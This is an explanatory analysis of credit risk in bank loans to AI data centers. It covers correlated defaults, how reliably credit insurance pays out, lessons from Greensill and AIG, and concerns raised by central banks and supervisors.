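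Demand for data center space is currently strong. North American capacity grew 19% a year in 2024 and 2025, yet the share in use kept rising, according to S&P Global's *More Power, Less Cushion* (2026). While demand is this strong, the owner of a finished building could replace a failed tenant quickly and perhaps raise the rent.

Power shortages also help owners of data centers that already have electricity. A company that wants capacity in 2027 can't get it from a site that will have no electricity until 2030, so it has to bid for buildings that are already connected. Axios reported in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that developers that signed power and equipment contracts early were opening new capacity quickly. A bank that lends to both finished and unfinished sites is partly protected, because the shortage that makes the unfinished sites riskier also makes the finished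 ones safer.

A loan on a finished campus with power, a hyperscaler's 15-year lease and steady repayments could avoid default in almost any of the situations described above. But strong rents, scarce space and high chip prices all depend on demand for AI, so lenders would lose these protections at the same time if that demand fell sharply.

### When loans default together

Two loans are *correlated* if a default on one makes a default on the other more likely. Data center loans can be correlated even when their borrowers have never dealt with each other. S&P Global lists power, energy costs, supply chains, permits, funding markets and the pace of AI adoption as shared risks that increasingly link defaults across the industry. Neighboring sites may also share contractors and a grid connection, according to EconoTimes's summary of an Aon analysis. Investors told S&P Global Ratings that leases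 and guarantees increasingly tie together project loans, asset-backed debt and the tenants' own borrowing.

Suppose a bank has ten $200 million data center loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting within five years. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance that five or more loans default is about 0.2%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a slump in demand for AI during those five years. In a slump, each loan has a 40% chance of default. Otherwise the chance is only 2.5%. The average is still 10%:

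(0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 2.5%) = 10%

But with a 40% chance of default on each loan, there is a 37% chance that at least five of the ten default. Without a slump, that is almost impossible. The overall chance is therefore:

0.2 × 37% ≈ 7%

| Defaults in five years | If the loans are unrelated | If a slump can hit them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 62% |
| Three or more | 7% | 17% |
| Five or more | 0.2% | 7% |
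| Average number | 1 | 1 |

The chance of losing half the loans is about 45 times as high when the loans are correlated, although no single loan is riskier. Correlated loans are also more likely to go five years without a default, so a bank could mistake a dangerous portfolio for a very safe one. The 20% and 40% are assumptions, and a milder slump would produce a smaller difference.

Moody's *Project Finance Data Alliance 2017 Study Results* (2019) found that defaults on oil and gas projects rose when oil prices fell, though the projects still did better than junk-rated oil companies. Long contracts may soften a slump for data centers too, at least while the tenants can pay.

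A slump would also increase the loss on each default, because several banks would be trying to sell or lease similar buildings at once. In the example, an average of four loans would default in a slump. The bank would lose $160 million if it lost 20% of each loan, the average for past project loans, and $480 million if it lost 60%. Lending in Texas, Norway and Malaysia instead of Texas alone could reduce the bank's exposure to a local power shortage. It would protect the bank much less from a fall in demand, because tenants in all three places may be selling computing power to the same AI companies.

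## Would the insurance pay, and who would bear the losses?

A slump in demand for AI could bring insurers dozens of claims on data center loans within a few months. An insurer might then dispute a bank's claim or not have enough money to pay it. Insurers have a very good record of paying banks, but that record comes mostly from small, largely unrelated claims.

### The record of paid claims

The most detailed figures come from London, where A2Z Risk Services collects data from brokers and insurers for three insurance trade bodies. In 2024 insurers paid all 185 claims from banks and other regulated financial institutions, worth $400.8 million, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Annual Trade Credit Claims Survey* (2025). Four payments were late because of administrative failures. Insurers also paid all 190 claims in 2022, worth $529.5 million, according to TXF's *CPRI claims are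 the dogs barking or merely growling*. That total was 48% lower than in 2021, which implies about $1 billion that year.

An older study, reported by Intelligent Insurer (2020), found that insurers paid more than $3.3 billion from 2007 to 2019 and paid all but 15 claims in full. In each of those 15 cases, the policyholder had broken a condition within its control. Insurers still paid more than $53 million toward those claims.

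The perfect scores for 2022 and 2024 are slightly less impressive than they look. The survey counts only claims that the insurer "was contractually required to accept", so it might leave out claims that an insurer had good grounds to reject or was still disputing. The data also comes from brokers and insurers, who both benefit from a good record.

Evidence from banks supports the same conclusion, however. Banks told IACPM that insurers had paid all their claims in 2023 and 2024, though nobody audited the answers. ITFA's *Credit Risk in Credit Insurance* (2024) describes a study of more than 1,000 claims on 150 defaulted loans at nine banks. ITFA, a trade body, paid for the study, and Global Credit Data carried it out. The banks lost nothing on the insured part of those loans, or 6% after adjusting for the delay in getting their money. At a discount rate of 5%, a 6% loss is equivalent to being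 paid in full about 15 months after the default.

These claims were very different from a claim on a data center loan. The average payment in 2024 was only $2.2 million, partly because the survey counts each missed installment as a separate claim. African claims made up 71% of the total by number and 54% by value. Public-sector borrowers accounted for most of the defaults, and the great majority of claims involved trade. In the earlier example of a $500 million data center loan, insurers paid the bank $300 million at once. That payment would equal three-quarters of everything insurers in the survey paid in 2024. An insurer has far more reason to examine a claim of that size for mistakes by the bank.

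The record starts in 2007, so it includes a severe recession. But insurers paid an average of only about $250 million a year through 2019, and none of these figures separates out losses from a collapse in a single industry to which insurers were heavily exposed. Insurers have misjudged this business before. An undated Insurance Insider story, *(Re)insurers face $2.5bn political risk loss*, linked an estimated $2.5 billion industry loss to insurers' rapid expansion into similar cover for Western banks.

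### Greensill and the risk of a dispute

The best-known recent dispute over credit insurance followed the collapse of Greensill Capital, a finance company based in London. Greensill paid companies' suppliers early and sold the resulting debts to investors, including four Credit Suisse funds that held about $10 billion. Insurance made the debts look safe enough to sell. Some of them depended on invoices that a borrower hoped to send to companies that might never buy from it.

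Much of Greensill's cover came through an Australian agency, the Bond & Credit Company, owned by the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine. In 2020 the agency concluded that one of its underwriters had exceeded his authority, and it declined to renew the cover. Policies protecting $4.6 billion of debt lapsed on March 1, 2021. Credit Suisse froze its Greensill-linked funds that day, and Greensill filed for insolvency a week later. When investors tried to claim, Tokio Marine argued that the policies were invalid and alleged that Greensill had misled the insurers. The dispute went to court in Australia.

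A bank that insures its own loans is in a stronger position than many of Greensill's investors, who relied on the insurance, because it has checked the borrower itself and keeps part of the risk. But its cover can also run out. If a bank has three years of cover on a five-year loan, insurers might refuse to cover the last two years.

Two of Greensill's other problems could easily recur. Banks also buy cover through agencies, so a bank needs proof that the agency's underwriter has authority to commit the insurers to such a large loan. A data center loan also involves many facts that insurers could later say the bank should have disclosed. For example, a bank's deal team might know that a site's grid connection is a year behind schedule, or that the tenant can leave if the building opens late, and not tell the insurers. If the tenant then left, the insurers could argue that the bank had withheld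 the most important fact about the loan.

### AIG, the bond insurers and the risk that insurers can't pay

AIG ran out of cash in 2008, before most of the debt it had protected had defaulted. Its swaps required it to hand collateral to banks if the protected securities lost value or its own credit rating fell. Both happened while AIG was also losing money on a separate securities-lending business. The Federal Reserve agreed that September to lend it up to $85 billion. A company financed by the Fed later bought many of the mortgage-linked securities behind the swaps, and because of the government rescue, the banks ended up with the full face value of those securities, about $62 billion.

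Ordinary loan insurance doesn't have this flaw, because the insurer pays only after the borrower misses a payment. Suppose insurers cover $5 billion of data center loans, and the loans fall to 85 cents on the dollar. Under a contract like AIG's, the insurers might have to post $750 million of collateral almost immediately, whereas under an ordinary loan policy they would owe nothing as long as the borrowers kept paying.

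The lack of collateral is much better for the insurer than for the bank. By the time AIG needed rescuing, its banks already held billions of dollars of its cash as collateral. A bank that buys insurance on a loan has no such collateral if the insurer fails three years later.

The bond insurers had a different weakness, which was that they sold almost nothing except guarantees. They began by guaranteeing US municipal bonds, which rarely default, and later added mortgage-backed securities. When US mortgages went bad, they had no other large business to absorb the losses. The two largest, MBIA and Ambac, had lost their AAA ratings by the end of June 2008, and their guarantees lost much of their value even though both companies were still paying claims. In July, Merrill Lynch accepted $500 million from a smaller bond insurer, XL Capital Assurance, to cancel $3.7 billion of protection, evidently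 preferring 13 cents on the dollar right away to waiting to see what the insurer could pay.

Large insurers that cover bank loans usually also insure ships, buildings and businesses, and they cap how much risk they take on any one industry. If those caps work, a data center slump should cause losses they can survive. As with the bond insurers, though, an insurer's downgrade can reduce a bank's capital relief even if the insurer keeps paying every claim.

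### Following the losses

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of data center loans and has insured half of each one. Twenty insurers each provide an equal share of the cover and have passed half of their risk to three reinsurers. In a slump, 30% of the loans default, and lenders eventually lose half of what they are owed on them. The second column of figures shows what would happen if five banks had the same loans and all used the same insurers.

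| | One bank | Five banks |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that default | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| Insurers' payments before the lenders sell any buildings | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Banks' final loss | $750 million | $3.75 billion |
| Final loss of each insurer, after reinsurance | $19 million | $94 million |
| Final loss of each reinsurer | $125 million | $625 million |

The banks bear half of the loss even when the insurance pays as agreed. The insurers' share looks manageable for one bank, but losses across several banks build up at the reinsurers, which may never have dealt with the banks. Reinsurers also need more cash at the start than they eventually lose. In the five-bank case, if insurers treat the defaulted loans as due in full, each reinsurer must pay $1.25 billion and recovers half only after the lenders sell the buildings.

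Damage to the insurers can then hurt the banks. Under the assumptions used earlier, if rating agencies downgraded all the insurers from AA- to A+, each bank would need about $137 million more capital for the $3.5 billion of cover on its healthy loans. Insurers that had reached their loss limits would also stop offering new cover when the banks most wanted it.

Banks also lend to insurers and issue letters of credit on their behalf, which are promises to pay on demand. Lloyd's lets its members count these letters as part of their capital. In an extreme case, a bank might have to pay out on a letter of credit so that a Lloyd's syndicate could pay the bank's own insurance claim.

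If the insurers could pay only part of what they owed, the bank's loss would grow:

| Share of the final claim that insurers pay | Bank's loss on $10 billion of loans |
|---|---|
| 100% | $750 million |
| 80% | $900 million |
| 50% | $1.13 billion |
| Nothing | $1.5 billion |

### When the same slump hurts the insurer

Insurance is least reliable when the event that causes the claims also weakens the insurer, which bankers call *wrong-way risk*. Fire insurance on a London house carries very little of this risk, because one house fire won't bankrupt the insurer. Insurance on a data center loan carries more, because a slump that causes one default probably causes others that the same insurer has to pay for.

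Take the earlier example of correlated loans, in which an AI slump had a 20% chance of happening and raised a loan's chance of default from 2.5% to 40% (10% on average). Now suppose that the insurer has an 8% chance of failing in a slump and a 0.5% chance otherwise, which averages 2%. If the two risks were unrelated, the chance that both the borrower and the insurer fail would be:

10% × 2% = 0.2%

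Because a slump affects both, the chance is really:

(0.2 × 40% × 8%) + (0.8 × 2.5% × 0.5%) ≈ 0.65%

The bank is therefore more than three times as likely to lose both the borrower and the insurer as it would estimate by assessing each separately. Still, the insurer would survive in more than 93% of cases where the borrower defaulted. The 8% is also a pessimistic assumption for a large insurer with many other businesses.

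ITFA reported no case among its 150 defaulted loans in which the insurer also failed, which is useful evidence about normal times. If the chance of the insurer failing had been 2% for each loan, and the cases were independent, there would have been only about a 5% chance of finding no such case. But at 0.5%, the example's figure for years *without* a slump, the chance of finding none would have been about half. The study therefore can't rule out the 8% figure.

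An AI slump could also reduce the value of insurers' investments. Insurers and reinsurers in the EU had 5.8% of their assets in private credit in mid-2025, up from 3.9% in late 2016, according to S&P Global's *Insurance Brief*. Life insurers hold most of this private credit. Of the €515 billion total in 2024, non-life insurers held about €75 billion and reinsurers about €24 billion. Many of the loans also have nothing to do with AI. Investment losses on data centers alone are therefore unlikely to bring down a European credit insurer. A general fall in stock and bond prices would be more dangerous, and the end of an AI boom could well cause one.

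### What supervisors said

Official warnings about AI debt have become sharper. In December 2025 the Bank of England said that deeper links between AI companies and credit markets could cause loan losses if share prices fell, according to Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*. Its report that month also warned that banks and other investors could all cut their risks at once, pushing prices down. By November 2026 it was worried about the many companies set up to own data centers, whose debts depend on leases, guarantees and other promises from hyperscalers. It estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

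The European Central Bank (ECB) compared AI's rapid move into debt with the dotcom and subprime bubbles (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). But the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) suggests that a fall in AI-related assets might not hurt euro area banks much directly, although losses could reach them through their close links with non-banks, such as investment funds and insurers. The Bank of England described the UK financial system as resilient so far.

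The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had already raised the issue of these links in October 2025. It found that several banks in the US and the euro area had more exposure to non-banks than tier 1 capital, their main cushion against losses, according to GlobalCapital's *Non-bank lenders raise ‘spectre’ of risk to stability, warns IMF*. In April 2026 it warned that tighter funding could strain AI borrowers, The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reported. But the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) described private credit as a growing problem that might be less urgent than government debt.

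Supervisors looking at risk transfer paid most attention to SRTs. In July 2026 the Bank of England cited them as an example of how risk can return to banks through non-banks, and said that the PRA was testing any proposed deal that looked unusually complex or weak. In November the ECB warned about banks' growing reliance on non-bank investors to protect some €630 billion of loans (Jakubowski, 2026, *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market*). Insurance on single loans creates a similar dependence, usually without the cash that SRT investors put up in advance.

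Global bodies were focused on other issues. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, published a report on financial firms' own use of AI. A month later, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors published a paper on life insurers' hard-to-value investments and their use of reinsurance abroad. The most concrete official judgment on loan insurance may still be the capital rule that makes some banks assume a 45% loss if an insurer fails.

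### Does insurance make the system safer?

The case for insurance is that a loss does less harm when many companies share it. A bank that loses $1.5 billion may lend less to everyone, including businesses unrelated to AI. Twenty insurers that lose $19 million each will probably just have a bad quarter. Depositors can also withdraw their money from a bank they no longer trust, but an insurer's losses on data centers don't entitle a company with a fire policy to a refund.

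A data center slump on its own also doesn't look large enough to stop most insurers from paying. By the rough estimate earlier, insurers might hold $10 billion to $19 billion of data center cover. If they lost 15% of it, as in the example, they would pay $1.5 billion to $2.9 billion. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, put insured losses from natural disasters at $137 billion in 2024. The comparison is a little generous to credit insurers, because the market for loan cover is much smaller than the one for natural disasters, and a few specialist firms could be badly hurt.

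The case against insurance depends mainly on what banks do with the capital it frees. IACPM found that banks bought 74% of the cover they held at the end of 2024 at least partly for capital relief. Suppose the bank in the example uses the $520 million of capital freed by its insurance to make another $4 billion of uninsured data center loans. Then the same slump causes losses of 15% on every group of loans.

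| | No insurance | Insurance on half the loans | Insurance, then $4 billion of new loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center loans | $10 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| Bank's loss | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $1.35 billion |
| Insurers' loss | Nothing | $750 million | $750 million |
| Total loss | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion |

With the new lending, the bank loses almost as much as it would have without insurance, and losses across the financial system are 40% higher. This is the outcome to worry about if Barclays bought cover to make room for more AI loans, as Bloomberg's sources said.

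The last column overstates the harm if another lender would have made the $4 billion of loans anyway. It also leaves out the benefit of an outside check on each loan. An insurer can discourage a bad loan by refusing to insure a loan to a weak borrower or by asking for a high premium. That check is worth less if the bank lends first and looks for insurance afterward, as Barclays and HSBC both seem to have done.

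Insurance can also make it harder to see who is exposed. Five banks held 55% of the cover in the IACPM survey, so many insurers probably depend on the same few customers. A bank may not know who reinsures its insurers or how many other banks' data center loans those insurers have covered.

In July the Bank of England urged market participants to understand the size and concentration of their exposures and the connections between them. A single bank can't do that fully because it can't see other banks' policies. The PRA is better placed, since it supervises banks, insurers and the Lloyd's market. It could ask each of them which data centers and tenants they are exposed to and compare the answers. It would need help from foreign supervisors to trace the risk passed to reinsurers in Bermuda, Germany or Switzerland.
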